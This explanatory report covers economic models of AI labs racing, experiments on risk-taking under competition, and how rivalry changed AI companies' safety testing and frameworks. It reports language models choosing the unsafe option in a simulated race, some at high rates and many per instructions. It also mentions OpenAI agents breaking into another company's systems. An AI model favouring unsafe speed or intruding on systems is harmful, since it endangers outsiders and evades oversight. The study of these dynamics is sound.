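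Markets and courts should work best against harms that are common, easy to trace, and small enough for the company to pay for. The harm from a chatbot that gives bad medical advice or leaks a customer's data fits that description fairly well. Customers can compare products, and a company that ignores such faults will lose business or lose in court.

Customer pressure and legal liability are weak safeguards against catastrophes. Customers can't judge the risk of something that has never happened, and most of the victims may never have bought the product. A company with $100 billion that does $1 trillion of harm can pay for at most a tenth of it, so it has reason to ignore the rest. In the worst cases, no courts would be left to hear a lawsuit. Askell and colleagues add that very fast progress could give one company a huge advantage before customers or courts had time to react.

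Only rules that apply before the harm can fill this gap, as drug regulation does by requiring trials before sale. Drug regulators can look at what happened to thousands of patients, but Askell and colleagues warned in 2019 that even AI developers had very little ability to measure how much harm a system might do. A regulator who cannot measure that harm may block safe models and approve dangerous ones. A national rule is also less effective if companies can move abroad or lose to foreign rivals that do not have to follow it.

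## When can rivals slow down without being forced to?

Rivals can slow down voluntarily if the danger of racing outweighs the growth it brings them, and if each soon sees whether the other has slowed down too. Even then they may go on racing, because each expects the other to. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) quotes an exchange at the World Economic Forum in January 2026 in which Demis Hassabis, head of Google DeepMind, and Dario Amodei both said they would favour a pause if every competitor joined it. Amodei added that such an agreement would be very hard to enforce.

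In a static model, each company chooses once, so it cannot make slowing down conditional on its rival doing the same. To study that kind of bargain, economists need models in which companies can react to each other.

### Two companies that watch each other

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, analyse two companies that can change speed at any moment. The model works like this:

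1. Each company picks a speed between 0 (a pause) and 1 (its maximum). Its capability is the total of its past progress.
2. Safety research raises a threshold, the level of capability that people can handle safely. The threshold rises at a fixed speed *g* between 0 and 1, so a company at full speed outruns it.
3. When the more capable company is above the threshold, a disaster can happen at any time. It would end both companies' profits for good.
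4. At full speed, a company's own progress raises its profit at a rate *α*, and its rival's progress lowers it at a rate *β*. Since *α* is larger than *β*, both companies earn more when they advance together.

A company that follows the *racing* strategy always develops at full speed. Under the *pacing* strategy, two tied companies race up to the threshold and then advance along it at speed *g*. If they are slightly above it, they pause until safety catches up. A company that is behind races to catch up, and the leader chooses its best response, which is often to slow down and wait.

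Suppose *α* is 20 per cent a year, *β* is 10 per cent and *g* is 0.5, so safety advances half as fast as the companies can. They discount future profits at a rate *r* of 30 per cent a year, and being above the threshold carries a 9 per cent yearly risk of disaster. The values come from one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, rescaled to years and simplified. If the risk instead grew as the companies moved further above the threshold, the 9 per cent would be the *effective hazard*, the constant risk that would make racing worth the same as it is under the growing risk.

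A steadily growing stream of profit is worth this year's profit divided by (discount rate − growth rate + hazard). If both companies race, profits grow by *α* − *β*, or 10 per cent a year, and each company is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.10 + 0.09) = 3.45 years of current profit. If both pace, profits grow by only *g*(*α* − *β*), or 5 per cent a year, but the hazard is zero, so each company is worth 1/(0.30 − 0.05) = 4 years of current profit.

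Joint pacing therefore pays at least as much as joint racing when

*r* − *g*(*α* − *β*) ≤ *r* − (*α* − *β*) + effective hazard.

The discount rate cancels, which leaves

effective hazard ≥ (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*).

The right-hand side is the growth both companies give up by pacing, here 5 per cent a year. Since the hazard is 9 per cent, both would rather pace.

### Why they may race anyway

This condition compares what the companies get if they both pace with what they get if they both race. But what they will do depends on which strategies are equilibria, and there are two cutoffs for that.

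| Effective hazard | In the example | Which strategies are equilibria? |
|---|---|---|
| Below (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) | Below 5% a year | Racing only |
| Between the cutoffs | 5% to 10% a year | Racing and pacing |
| Above (1 − *g*)*α* | Above 10% a year | Pacing only |

The lower cutoff is the same as the condition for joint pacing to be better than joint racing. A company that races while its rival paces does at least as well as if both raced, because the rival's slower progress hurts it less. It will therefore never accept pacing that leaves it worse off than joint racing would.

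The upper cutoff applies to a leader whose rival will race whatever happens. If the leader slows down, it gives up 10 per cent a year of its own growth without the benefit of a slower rival. It gains only some safe time until the rival catches up, so slowing down is worthwhile only if the hazard is above 10 per cent.

At 9 per cent, whether a company should slow down depends on what it expects its rival to do. Suppose company A is exactly at the threshold and company B is behind by one year of full-speed work. If A slows to half speed, B catches up in two years. A's position is worth 3.70 years of its current profit if B then paces too, but only 3.40 if B keeps racing. Racing from the start is worth 3.45. A should therefore slow down if it trusts B to join it, and race otherwise. The companies can also sustain pacing by threatening to race forever if either one breaks the pattern.

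"Low" hazard here means low compared with the growth in profits. The companies still race when the hazard is 4 per cent a year, which gives a 55 per cent chance of disaster within 20 years. Fudenberg and Koh count only the companies' own losses, and note that companies that cared about the harm to everyone else would pace more readily.

Faster safety research favours pacing because the companies then give up less growth. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in the example, the cutoffs fall to 2.5 and 5 per cent, so racing is no longer an equilibrium at a 9 per cent hazard. But racing can remain an equilibrium even when safety advances almost as fast as the companies, if the danger starts at zero and grows in proportion to the distance above the threshold.

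Pacing also has to start early. While tied companies wait above the threshold, their profits don't grow and the danger continues. In the example, they prefer waiting to racing only if safety can catch up within about 15 months. Companies that would have to wait longer keep racing, even though both would have preferred to pace from the beginning.

### What hidden models change

The model so far assumes that each company sees its rival's progress immediately. In practice, labs use their newest models internally before anyone outside knows what those models can do. Fudenberg and Koh therefore add a lag *L* between building a model and releasing it. A company that breaks the pattern can now race unseen for that long and build a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). Its rival starts racing once it finds out, but can't eliminate that lead.

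Pacing can survive much more secrecy when the danger is greater. By the paper's formula, pacing in the example holds with a lag of up to about six years if the hazard is 9 per cent, but only up to five months if it is 5.5 per cent, just above the minimum. Companies could shorten the lag by letting outsiders such as the evaluation group METR follow their internal research. The calculation assumes that a model creates no danger before its release, which is doubtful for AI that already does research inside a lab.

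Openness helps here because a company that can see its rival slow down can respond by slowing down too, whereas static models suggest that it can be safer if rivals don't know each other's capabilities. In Fudenberg and Koh's earlier model, where a company that stops can never restart, both companies may race until disaster strikes if news of a stop travels too slowly. But when news travels faster, each company loses less by waiting for the other to stop first. If the companies only partly trust each other to be rational, a little more transparency can therefore destroy an equilibrium in which both stop early, while much more transparency restores it. If they have very little of this trust, they always race.

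### Three reasons for speed

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, by the economist Li Gan, compares the strength of the three reasons labs hurry. The model follows three labs through a "takeoff", from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses a fixed share of its compute for capability research. Safety knowledge builds up over time, so a slower lab knows more when it reaches each dangerous level.

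Gan assumes that a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months and carries a 75 per cent chance of catastrophe. Nobody has measured either number. Both come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* (2026), which gives them "for the sake of example". Gan also assumes that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research, and sets the strength of competition so that they choose to. The model therefore can't prove that competition makes labs fast, but it shows how strong competition must be if they are that fast, and what would happen without it.

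A lab accepts another month of delay only if the delay reduces the danger by enough. The three reasons for speed add up to the reduction it requires, in percentage points of cumulative hazard (close to a probability when the danger is small):

- **Discounting** requires 0.25 points, because profits that come a month later are worth less.
- **The shared hazard** adds 0.50. A catastrophe would ruin all three labs, but each counts only its own loss.
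- **The contest** adds 7.5, because a month's delay makes a lab less likely to win the commercial prize. A lab one year ahead of two equal rivals has a 55 per cent chance of winning it, compared with 33 per cent if all three are level.

A racing lab therefore refuses any delay that reduces the danger by less than about 8.3 points a month. Under a common rule that sets one research share for all three labs to maximise their joint value, a reduction of 0.25 points a month is enough to justify a delay.

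| | Compute for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three racing labs | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Each lab counts all the danger its own research adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| No contest for the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Removing the contest alone closes 91 per cent of the gap between racing and the common rule, but if labs already count all the danger they add, removing it closes only another 39 per cent. The average of the two is 65 per cent. It falls to 44 per cent if the assumed chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25 per cent instead of 75, so how much of the haste to blame on competition depends on how dangerous AI is.

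The number of labs also matters. In the same contest, two labs would spend 11 per cent of their compute on capability research and face a 53 per cent chance of catastrophe, while four or five labs would spend 95 per cent and face an 81 per cent chance.

The common rule almost stops capability research, partly because the model leaves out what labs earn from customers during the takeoff and what the public gains from better AI. If the rule could delay the takeoff by at most 12 months, the best research share would be 7.7 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 47 per cent.

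Another reason is that cutting research delays a lab surprisingly little. If a lab halves its research share from 50 to 25 per cent, the takeoff lasts 22.1 months instead of 18:

1. Quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace, so halving it divides the pace by the square root of 2, about 1.41.
2. Because compute keeps growing, the pace at a fixed share doubles every 12 months. The research done in *T* months is therefore proportional to 2^(*T*/12) − 1, which is 1.83 after 18 months.
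3. At half the share, the lab needs to reach 1.83 × 1.41 = 2.59 on the same scale. That requires 2^(*T*/12) = 3.59, so *T* is 22.1 months.

AI also speeds up research as it improves, but this speedup depends only on how capable the AI is, so it is the same in both cases and cancels out.

### One careful company, or a rule for all

If one of the three labs unilaterally cuts its research to 0.06 per cent of compute, the other two cut theirs only from 50 to 35 per cent, and the chance of catastrophe falls from 75 to 57 per cent. This drop is 27 per cent of the reduction the common rule would achieve. A joint pledge would not hold either, because each lab could gain by speeding up again.

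More safety research also reduces the risk less than it seems to. If every lab raised safety research from 5 to 25 per cent of its compute, the labs would feel safer going faster and would raise capability research to 75 per cent. The chance of catastrophe would fall to 54 per cent, compared with 4 per cent if a common rule also limited speed. Gan therefore expects the White House accord of September 2026, which covers safety controls but not speed, to leave the race as fast as before.

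A rule that binds only one country's labs leaves foreign rivals free to catch up. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, considers a country that halts its labs while six months ahead. Its rival needs 12 months to catch up, because the rival at first gets about four-fifths of its progress from the leader's ideas and has less left to copy as it gets closer.

If both countries pause, neither falls behind, but the agreement gets harder to keep. Compute keeps growing during the pause, so the longer it lasts, the faster a country that secretly restarted could advance. A follower that would need 12 months to reach the frozen frontier at the start of the pause would need less than six after two years. With less time to respond to cheating, each country has to spend more on monitoring. In Gan's example, voluntary cooperation stops being worth its cost after 18.9 months. Halving the cost of monitoring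 extends that to 31.8 months, and doubling it rules out an agreement from the start.

### What if labs published everything?

Labs would also slow to the pace of the common rule, without any limit on research, if each immediately published every capability finding. They would all work from the same knowledge, so none could get ahead. Each lab's research would bring forward every lab's profits and add to the common danger in the same proportion, so each lab would weigh speed against danger as the whole industry would.

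Real publication falls short of this. A lab that publishes three months late has a three-month head start, and any lab would gain by keeping its best findings to itself, so somebody would have to enforce the rule. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also leaves out foreign rivals, who could read the findings too.

AI Futures Project suggests requiring each lab to spend perhaps 25 per cent of its compute on safety research and to publish the results and most of the code. If a lab used this compute to make its models more capable, its competitors would share the benefit, though only that lab had spent the compute. Regulators would then not have to decide which research counts as safety, which is often unclear.

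### Why a greater danger may not deter anyone

In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies slow down when the danger is great enough. Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that danger may not slow companies down when they are racing for a single prize.

Suppose two rivals can each deploy a very powerful AI, which costs 20 to deploy and has an 80 per cent chance of being safe. If it is safe, it is worth 100 to whoever deploys first and nothing to the other. If it isn't, each side loses 600. The first to deploy can expect 0.8 × 100 − 0.2 × 600 − 20 = −60. The other can expect −0.2 × 600 = −120, because the catastrophe hits it too. Each would therefore rather deploy first than let the other do so, although both would be better off if neither deployed.

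If the catastrophe were ten times worse, going first would be worth −1,140 and going second −1,200. The advantage of going first would still be 60, because the loss from a catastrophe is the same for both sides and cancels out. In this example, the rivals race to deploy once the AI is worth more than 25. Deploying it is worthwhile in itself only if it is worth more than 175, or 1,525 with the larger catastrophe. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", and it grows with the danger.

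The danger can even speed up the race if each side thinks it is more careful than the other. If a company believes its rival's AI has only a 70 per cent chance of being safe, going second is worth −180, and the advantage of going first doubles to 120. With the larger catastrophe, the advantage is 660. Tan points out that Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman have all justified competing by saying that others would develop AI less responsibly.

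The cancellation depends on the assumption that if one side waits, the other will certainly deploy. If a company instead thinks its rival might wait too, then with the original numbers it should deploy only if it thinks the rival is more than 50 per cent likely to deploy. With the larger catastrophe, that threshold rises to 95 per cent. A greater danger therefore does deter a company that has any real hope its rival will wait. Tan notes that enough danger can also sustain cooperation in a RAND model where rivals choose before the race begins.

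Tan proposes two ways to change the payoffs. A company could post a deposit that it would lose by deploying an unsafe AI. To make the company wait as long as the two sides' joint interest requires, the deposit would have to be twice what each side loses in a catastrophe. In Tan's example, that is 1,200 for an AI worth 100. Tan concedes that nobody could pay such a sum in a real existential catastrophe. Sharing the prize is more practical. In the example, neither side would deploy too early if the second side got 46 per cent of the prize. Monitoring helps while it shows that the rival is far from finished, but it could make the other side rush if it shows that the rival is nearly ready.

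### Where the models differ

| | Fudenberg and Koh | *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* | Tan |
|---|---|---|---|
| **What does each side choose?** | Its speed, at every moment | One research share for the whole takeoff | Whether to deploy first |
| **How can it respond to a rival?** | By slowing down or speeding up | It can't | By deploying first |
| **What does holding back achieve?** | No danger, if both stay at the threshold | Less danger with each month of delay | Nothing, because the rival deploys |
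| **What does the loser get?** | Lower profits | Its business, but not the prize | Almost nothing |

Like the companies in Fudenberg and Koh's model, today's labs watch each other's releases, change their plans often and can earn a great deal in second place. That makes a voluntary slowdown more plausible than the other two models suggest. It would become less plausible if self-improving AI gave the winner a permanent lead, or if labs kept their best AI models hidden for longer.

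All three models also assume that the rivals agree on how dangerous AI is, except where Tan lets each side believe that its own AI is safer. In the first example, a company that puts the hazard at 9 per cent a year prefers joint pacing, but one that puts it at 4 per cent prefers to race. The first company can't change the second's preference by slowing down, and has to convince it that the hazard is higher than it thinks.

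## Do people cut safety when they race?

People often cut safety when they race. Volunteers in a simulated AI race chose the unsafe option more than half the time, even when it was likely to cost them their winnings. Biologists do measurably worse work on the proteins that rivals are most likely to be studying. But American airlines did not become more dangerous when they began to compete on price.

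### A race between two volunteers

Fernández Domingos and Han (2026), in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, recruited 471 people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. In all, 340 of them finished. Each played one race against an anonymous opponent, with both in the role of companies developing a technology. The rules were:

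- In every round, both players choose at the same time. Safe development moves a player 1 step forward and unsafe development 1.5 steps.
- If both choose safe, each earns 1 point. If both choose unsafe, each earns 2. If only one chooses unsafe, that player earns 2.4 and the other 0.6.
- The race lasts at least five rounds. From the fifth on, each round has a 20 per cent chance of being the last, so the average race lasts nine rounds and nobody can plan for the end.
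- The player who is ahead at the end gets another 100 points, worth £2. Tied players get 50 each.
- The winner may then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race, as may each player in a tie. The chance of this is a maximum risk multiplied by the share of rounds in which that player chose unsafe. The loser faces no such risk.

The maximum risk was 10, 60 or 90 per cent, depending on the group. The invented race below uses 60 per cent. Player A plays safe in the first round and then copies whatever B did in the previous round.

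| Round | A | B | Points for A and B | Total steps of A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 and 2.4 | 1 and 1.5 |
| 2 | Unsafe | Unsafe | 2 and 2 | 2.5 and 3 |
| 3 | Unsafe | Safe | 2.4 and 0.6 | 4 and 4 |
| 4 | Safe | Safe | 1 and 1 | 5 and 5 |
| 5 | Safe | Unsafe | 0.6 and 2.4 | 6 and 6.5 |

If the race ends here, B wins by half a step and has 108.4 points. B chose unsafe in three rounds out of five, so the risk of a setback is 0.6 × 60 = 36 per cent. B can therefore expect 0.64 × 108.4 = 69.4 points, and A keeps 6.6.

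If B had chosen safe in round 5, the players would have tied, and B would have had 57 points and a 24 per cent risk, for an expected score of 43.3. The last unsafe choice therefore raised B's expected score by 26 points. The gain would have been 47 points with a maximum risk of 10 per cent and 13 points with a maximum of 90 per cent, so a lead of half a step can justify a large risk when a race is close.

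The next table shows how often people chose unsafe from the second round on, and what each player could expect from an average race if both always made the same choice.

| Maximum risk | Unsafe choices | Points each if both are always safe | Points each if both are always unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 64.0% | 59 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 55.8% | 59 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 56.4% | 59 | 6.8 |

In the 10 per cent group, two reckless players would do slightly better than two careful ones, so choosing unsafe was not a mistake. In the 90 per cent group, two reckless players would lose almost everything. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted more caution at 90 per cent than at 60, but people chose unsafe about as often in both groups. They added the 10 per cent group later, and people in it took more risks than people in the other two. Players' general taste for risk, measured beforehand by a choice between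 gambles, did not predict how they raced.

Everyone in this experiment had a rival, so it can't show how much of the risk-taking was due to competition. Unsafe development also paid more in every round, so some people would probably have chosen it even if playing alone. *Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* provides more direct evidence from a different experiment, in which people who had to compete to be first gathered less information.

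### What went with unsafe choices

The best predictor of an unsafe choice was the opponent's previous move. In a level race, if a player had just chosen safe, the odds that they would choose unsafe next were about 1.8 times as high when the opponent had just chosen unsafe, enough to raise a 50 per cent chance to 65 per cent. But some pairs may have been more reckless than others throughout, and an analysis that allows for this puts the figure at only 1.3, which narrowly misses statistical significance. People whose first choice was unsafe also tended to make more unsafe choices later.

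The evidence that players take more risk when they fall behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose safe, a player's odds of choosing unsafe were about 34 per cent higher for each step they were behind. This result is barely significant, and it stops being significant if the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen unsafe, those who were ahead took slightly more risk than those who were behind. Fernández Domingos and Han did not plan these tests in advance and call them exploratory.

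To explain the results, they built an evolutionary model with four strategies:

- **Always Safe**
- **Always Unsafe**
- **Conditionally Safe**, which starts safe and then copies the opponent's previous move
- **Conditionally Antisocial Safe**, which starts unsafe and then copies in the same way

Members of a simulated population play the race. They tend to switch to strategies that earn more, but occasionally pick one at random. Always Unsafe becomes the most common strategy when the maximum risk is 10 per cent, Conditionally Antisocial Safe when it is 60 per cent, and Conditionally Safe when it is 90 per cent.

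Conditionally Safe does well at 90 per cent because it avoids the setback by losing to an opponent who always chooses unsafe. It falls half a step behind in the first round, stays there, and earns 16.6 points in an average race. A player who matched the opponent from the start could expect 6.8. A company that comes second in AI has no such protection if the winner's system causes a catastrophe.

The model gets the direction of the differences between risk levels roughly right, but it also predicts far bigger differences than people showed. If its members respond strongly to earnings, they choose unsafe about 99, 98 and 2 per cent of the time at the three risk levels. To get close to the real figures, Fernández Domingos and Han had to make them respond very weakly. A member who meets someone earning 50 points more then switches to that person's strategy only 62 per cent of the time, compared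 with 50 per cent if they earn the same. People's choices depended much less on the payoffs than the model would predict.

### Language models in the same race

In *Humans Are More Diverse* (August 2026), Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues, including Fernández Domingos and Han, had language models play the same game against copies of themselves. Over the first five rounds, people chose the unsafe option 56 per cent of the time. The seven models ranged from 17 per cent for OpenAI's GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5 at 22 per cent and Claude Opus 5 at 33 per cent.

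The models' play varied much less than people's. Pham and colleagues sorted the races into eleven common patterns of play and found all eleven among the human players, while every Claude Opus 5 race fitted one of two. Opus 5 almost always chose the unsafe option at the lowest risk level and almost never at the highest, which suits the payoffs better than people's choices did. GPT-5-nano was cautious at every risk level.

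Telling a model that its company's executive was very risk-seeking rather than very risk-averse raised the share of unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points. An AI agent that makes such decisions for a company may therefore be about as careful as it is told to be. This sensitivity to instructions also makes the simulations poor evidence of how human executives would behave.

Two OpenAI models also raced in groups of three, four and five.

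| | Three players | Four players | Five players |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5-nano** | 16.2% unsafe | 26.8% | 21.9% |
| **GPT-5.4-nano** | 83.7% unsafe | 87.0% | 84.0% |

Neither model chose the unsafe option steadily more often as the group grew. Without special instructions, GPT-5-nano chose it 33 per cent of the time when it was last and 20 per cent when it was leading, but position made little difference for GPT-5.4-nano. Each figure in the table comes from only 30 races, and adding players also changed the payoffs. These results therefore can't settle the theorists' disagreement about whether more competitors make a race more dangerous.

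A model can also make a legal move without understanding the game. Pham and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and found that it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but could work out how a move changed the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. The larger models may well do better, but the test didn't include them.

### Biologists who fear being beaten

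Structural biologists work out the three-dimensional shapes of proteins, and the first team to publish a protein's shape gets most of the credit. Scientists deposit their results in the Protein Data Bank, a public archive that scores how well each proposed shape fits the experimental data. *Race to the Bottom* (Hill and Stein, 2025) used these scores to measure how competition affects the quality of research.

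They studied 20,434 structures and predicted how often other researchers would cite each result, using facts known before the work began, such as the type of protein and how many papers already discussed it. They then compared structures at the 90th percentile of predicted citations with those at the 10th. Scientists outside the large public mapping projects were about 60 per cent more likely to face a competing team on the promising structures. These scientists also finished the promising structures more than two months sooner, and the quality was about 0.7 standard deviations lower.

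Adjusting for the size of the protein, since important proteins may be harder to work on, reduced the quality gap by only about a tenth. The gap also appeared between different projects led by the same scientist.

Hill and Stein's best evidence comes from comparing other scientists with structural-genomics groups, publicly funded teams whose mission is to map as wide a range of proteins as possible. These groups publish papers on only about a fifth of their structures, compared with more than four-fifths for other scientists, so they lose less if somebody beats them. On unpromising proteins, the two did work of similar quality. As proteins became more promising, quality fell much faster among the other scientists, who cared more about being first. They also worked faster on promising proteins, while the structural-genomics groups took slightly longer.

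Hill and Stein estimate from this difference that competition shortens work on a promising structure by more than four months and lowers its quality by 0.4 standard deviations. That drop would move a structure from the middle of the quality ranking to about the 34th percentile. The estimate assumes that promising proteins are no harder for one kind of scientist than for the other. Hill and Stein also ran a survey experiment in several sciences, which supports the estimate. Researchers asked to imagine strong competition said they would work faster and do fewer quality checks.

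The scientists rushed even though coming second still had considerable value. Hill and Stein (2023), in *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, found that teams who lost such a race were only 2.6 per cent less likely to publish, though the winners got more attention. So people can cut corners even when a contest isn't winner-takes-all.

Later teams recovered most of the lost quality, usually by repeating the whole experiment, which cost more than it would have for the first team to take more time. Hill and Stein estimate that this work, at about $120,000 per structure, has cost between $2.3 billion and $6.6 billion since 1971.

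### Airlines after deregulation

Until 1978 the US government controlled which routes airlines could fly and what they could charge. Many people feared that price competition would lead airlines to spend less on maintenance and training. Accident rates had been falling for decades. Rose, an economist at MIT, extended the trend of 1955 to 1977 into the following years and found that actual rates up to 1986 were close to it or slightly below.

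Competition could still make flying less safe by reducing airlines' profits. In *Profitability and Product Quality*, Rose studied 35 large airlines from 1957 to 1986 and found that lower profits were associated with more accidents, mainly at the smaller carriers.

Deregulation let airlines set their own fares and routes but left the safety rules in place. The Federal Aviation Administration could still ground an aircraft or an entire airline. A crash is also impossible to hide, and it kills the airline's own customers and crew. The airlines' record therefore shows that fierce competition is compatible with safety when a regulator enforces minimum standards and failures are obvious. It provides little evidence about what airlines would have done without the regulator.

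### How far this carries to AI companies

The volunteers were playing for about £2, and a setback could only take away what they had just won. An AI company competes for billions, but a disaster could also destroy the business it already has. These higher stakes could make its leaders more reckless or more careful than the volunteers. The biologists are a better guide because they were risking their reputations on work that took months or years.

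Professional norms probably help less than one might hope. Biologists rushed even though they are trained to value careful work and, unlike anonymous players, have peers who can look up the quality score of every structure they deposit. AI companies may likewise rush their safety tests even if they publish the results.

A volunteer also decides alone, within two minutes. At a company, a safety team or a lawyer can delay a rash decision. But managers can overrule them, and perhaps nobody feels personally responsible. The evidence from the structural-genomics groups suggests that what an organisation rewards matters. An AI company that promotes people for fast releases would probably test less carefully than one that also promotes them for finding problems.

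The biggest difference is that unsafe AI can hurt outsiders, whereas an unsafe choice in the experiment could set back only the player who made it. People still made unsafe choices. A company that ignores harm to outsiders has even less reason to hold back, though some people take more care when others are in danger. Poor protein structures also burden outsiders, but another laboratory can repeat the work, which wouldn't help if a model turned out to be dangerous after its weights were published.

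Some AI failures are a little like plane crashes, because customers notice them at once. But if a company skips a test of whether its model would help someone make biological weapons, outsiders may not find out until much later, as with a skipped quality check in a laboratory. AI companies are therefore more likely to cut these less visible tests when a rival is close.

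## What has competition done to safety work inside AI companies?

Competition has pushed AI companies to test new models faster and to make some of their safety promises depend on what their rivals do. It has also rewarded them for making models more reliable and for copying one another's precautions. The companies publish too little for anyone to measure which effect is larger.

### Measuring safety work

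A company can invest in safety by assigning people or compute to it, testing models for longer, or delaying a release, but any of these can be a misleading measure of that investment.

| Measure | What to count | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff** | People who test models or study how to control them | The same engineer may count as safety staff at one company and product staff at another |
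| **Compute** | Chips used for safety research, filters and monitoring | The share can fall while the amount grows |
| **Testing time** | Days between finishing a model and releasing it | Automated tests get more done in a day |
| **Delay** | Weeks a company waits in order to fix a danger | The company may give safety as the reason for a delay that had other causes |

Suppose a company spends $1 billion a year on compute, with 10 per cent going to safety. Three years later it spends $10 billion a year, with 4 per cent going to safety. Its annual safety budget has grown from $100 million to $400 million, but safety's share of the total has fallen by more than half. The amount is the better guide if safety problems stay about as hard as before, while the share is better if they get harder as models improve.

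AI companies only occasionally disclose how much compute they devote to safety. In 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the compute it had secured by then to a team studying how to control superintelligence. *Fortune* reported in 2024 that the team never received it, and OpenAI disbanded the team that year. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI's new monitoring of its models has a compute overhead of about 20 per cent. If that means 20 units of monitoring for every 100 units of other work, a company with a fixed supply of chips can do only 83 per cent (100/120) as much other work as it could without monitoring, which is a large loss when chips are scarce.

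To isolate the effect of competition, a researcher would have to compare models a company released with a rival close behind to models it released without one. Hill and Stein could do something similar for protein structures because a public archive has a score for each one, but there is no such archive for AI safety tests. Even a complete series of figures would be hard to interpret, because competition, revenue, regulation, model abilities and the automation of tests have all increased together since 2023.

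### Testing time

In April 2025 the *Financial Times*, which had spoken to eight people familiar with the tests, reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside groups only days to assess new models. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, while some testers in 2025 had less than a week. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) adds that the eight people also described fewer resources and less thorough work. One current tester said, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less."

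OpenAI gave a partial explanation four days later in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). It said it could now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new training run, so it had built automated tests that could keep up. Experts would still examine some questions in depth.

This accounts for some of the change. If a company releases one entirely new model a year, it may need 26 weeks of tests. If it releases ten small improvements, most earlier results probably still hold, and a week for each may be enough. But automated tests mostly look for dangers people have already thought of, and testers need time to find the others. OpenAI's testers knew about the automated tests and still thought they had too little time. Haste is therefore the best explanation of the rest, and competition probably caused much of it, though it's hard to say how much because OpenAI would have liked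 to earn money sooner even without rivals.

No comparable account of testing times in 2026 seems to be public. Google released four models in seven weeks that autumn, so it must have tested them quickly or several at once. On 17 November, the day it released GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), with sections on biological weapons, hacking, self-improvement and the model's use inside the company. Two weeks later the British government's testers at AISI published their own results in *Cyber Testing of GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra* (2026). Outsiders can therefore learn a good deal about which tests a model went through, but not whether the testers had enough time.

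### OpenAI's clause about its rivals

A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. OpenAI's April 2025 framework lets the company adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI says it would first do four things:

1. confirm that the risks have really changed;
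2. announce publicly that it is making an adjustment;
3. check that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
4. keep its own safeguards at a more protective level.

Competition explains this clause, which would have no purpose without rivals. The fourth condition limits how far the clause can lower standards. If every developer had to stay more protective than the rival it was reacting to, the least careful developer could never use the clause, and standards could not fall below that developer's level. A developer without any such rule could still pull the others' standards down towards its own.

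The same update removed persuasion from the framework, so OpenAI no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk (Goldman and Kahn, 2025, *OpenAI updated its safety framework*). OpenAI now deals with them through usage rules and investigations of misuse. Under its new criteria, a tracked risk must be measurable, and its harm must be instantaneous or impossible to remedy. Slow political manipulation does not easily meet either requirement. Technical difficulty probably explains this change better than competition does, although a shorter list of risks also speeds up releases.

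In August 2026 OpenAI began to rewrite the framework again, this time because its models had become more dangerous. Its agents had broken into another company's systems in July, and it suspected that its next model, Astra, might reach "Critical", the highest danger level for hacking. On 1 September OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* that the model had reached that level. With the right tools, Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. The framework requires safeguards for such a model during development as well as before release.

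### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published the first framework of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy consisted of "if-then" commitments. If a model reached a certain level of dangerous ability, Anthropic would apply stricter safeguards. If the safeguards weren't ready, it would pause development and deployment.

The promise always had an exception. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by Williams and Freund, traces it through the successive versions. At first Anthropic could loosen its rules only in an extreme emergency, such as a reckless developer about to cause a global catastrophe. From the second version, in October 2024, it could loosen them if another developer was about to pass one of its danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. This exception was in a footnote, and many people believed the promise was binding.

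Anthropic also made smaller changes that had little to do with rivals. In 2024 it finished one round of tests three days late, then extended the interval between rounds from three months to six, partly to avoid rushed work. In May 2025, the month it first applied its third level of safeguards, it dropped the requirement that this level stop sophisticated insiders. Anthropic records that the exemption had previously covered only insiders working for a state. Stopping sophisticated insiders is difficult and expensive, and the company had a deadline to meet.

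In February 2026 Anthropic dropped the promise to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes the decision to a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused to improve its safeguards while others continued without strong safeguards, the least careful developers would set the pace, and the one that paused could no longer do useful safety research. The company told Business Insider that the change reflected "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation, Firstpost reports. One executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to Semafor.

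Three narrower commitments about competitors replaced the promise. They mostly concern "highly capable" models, such as one that could compress two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into a single year.

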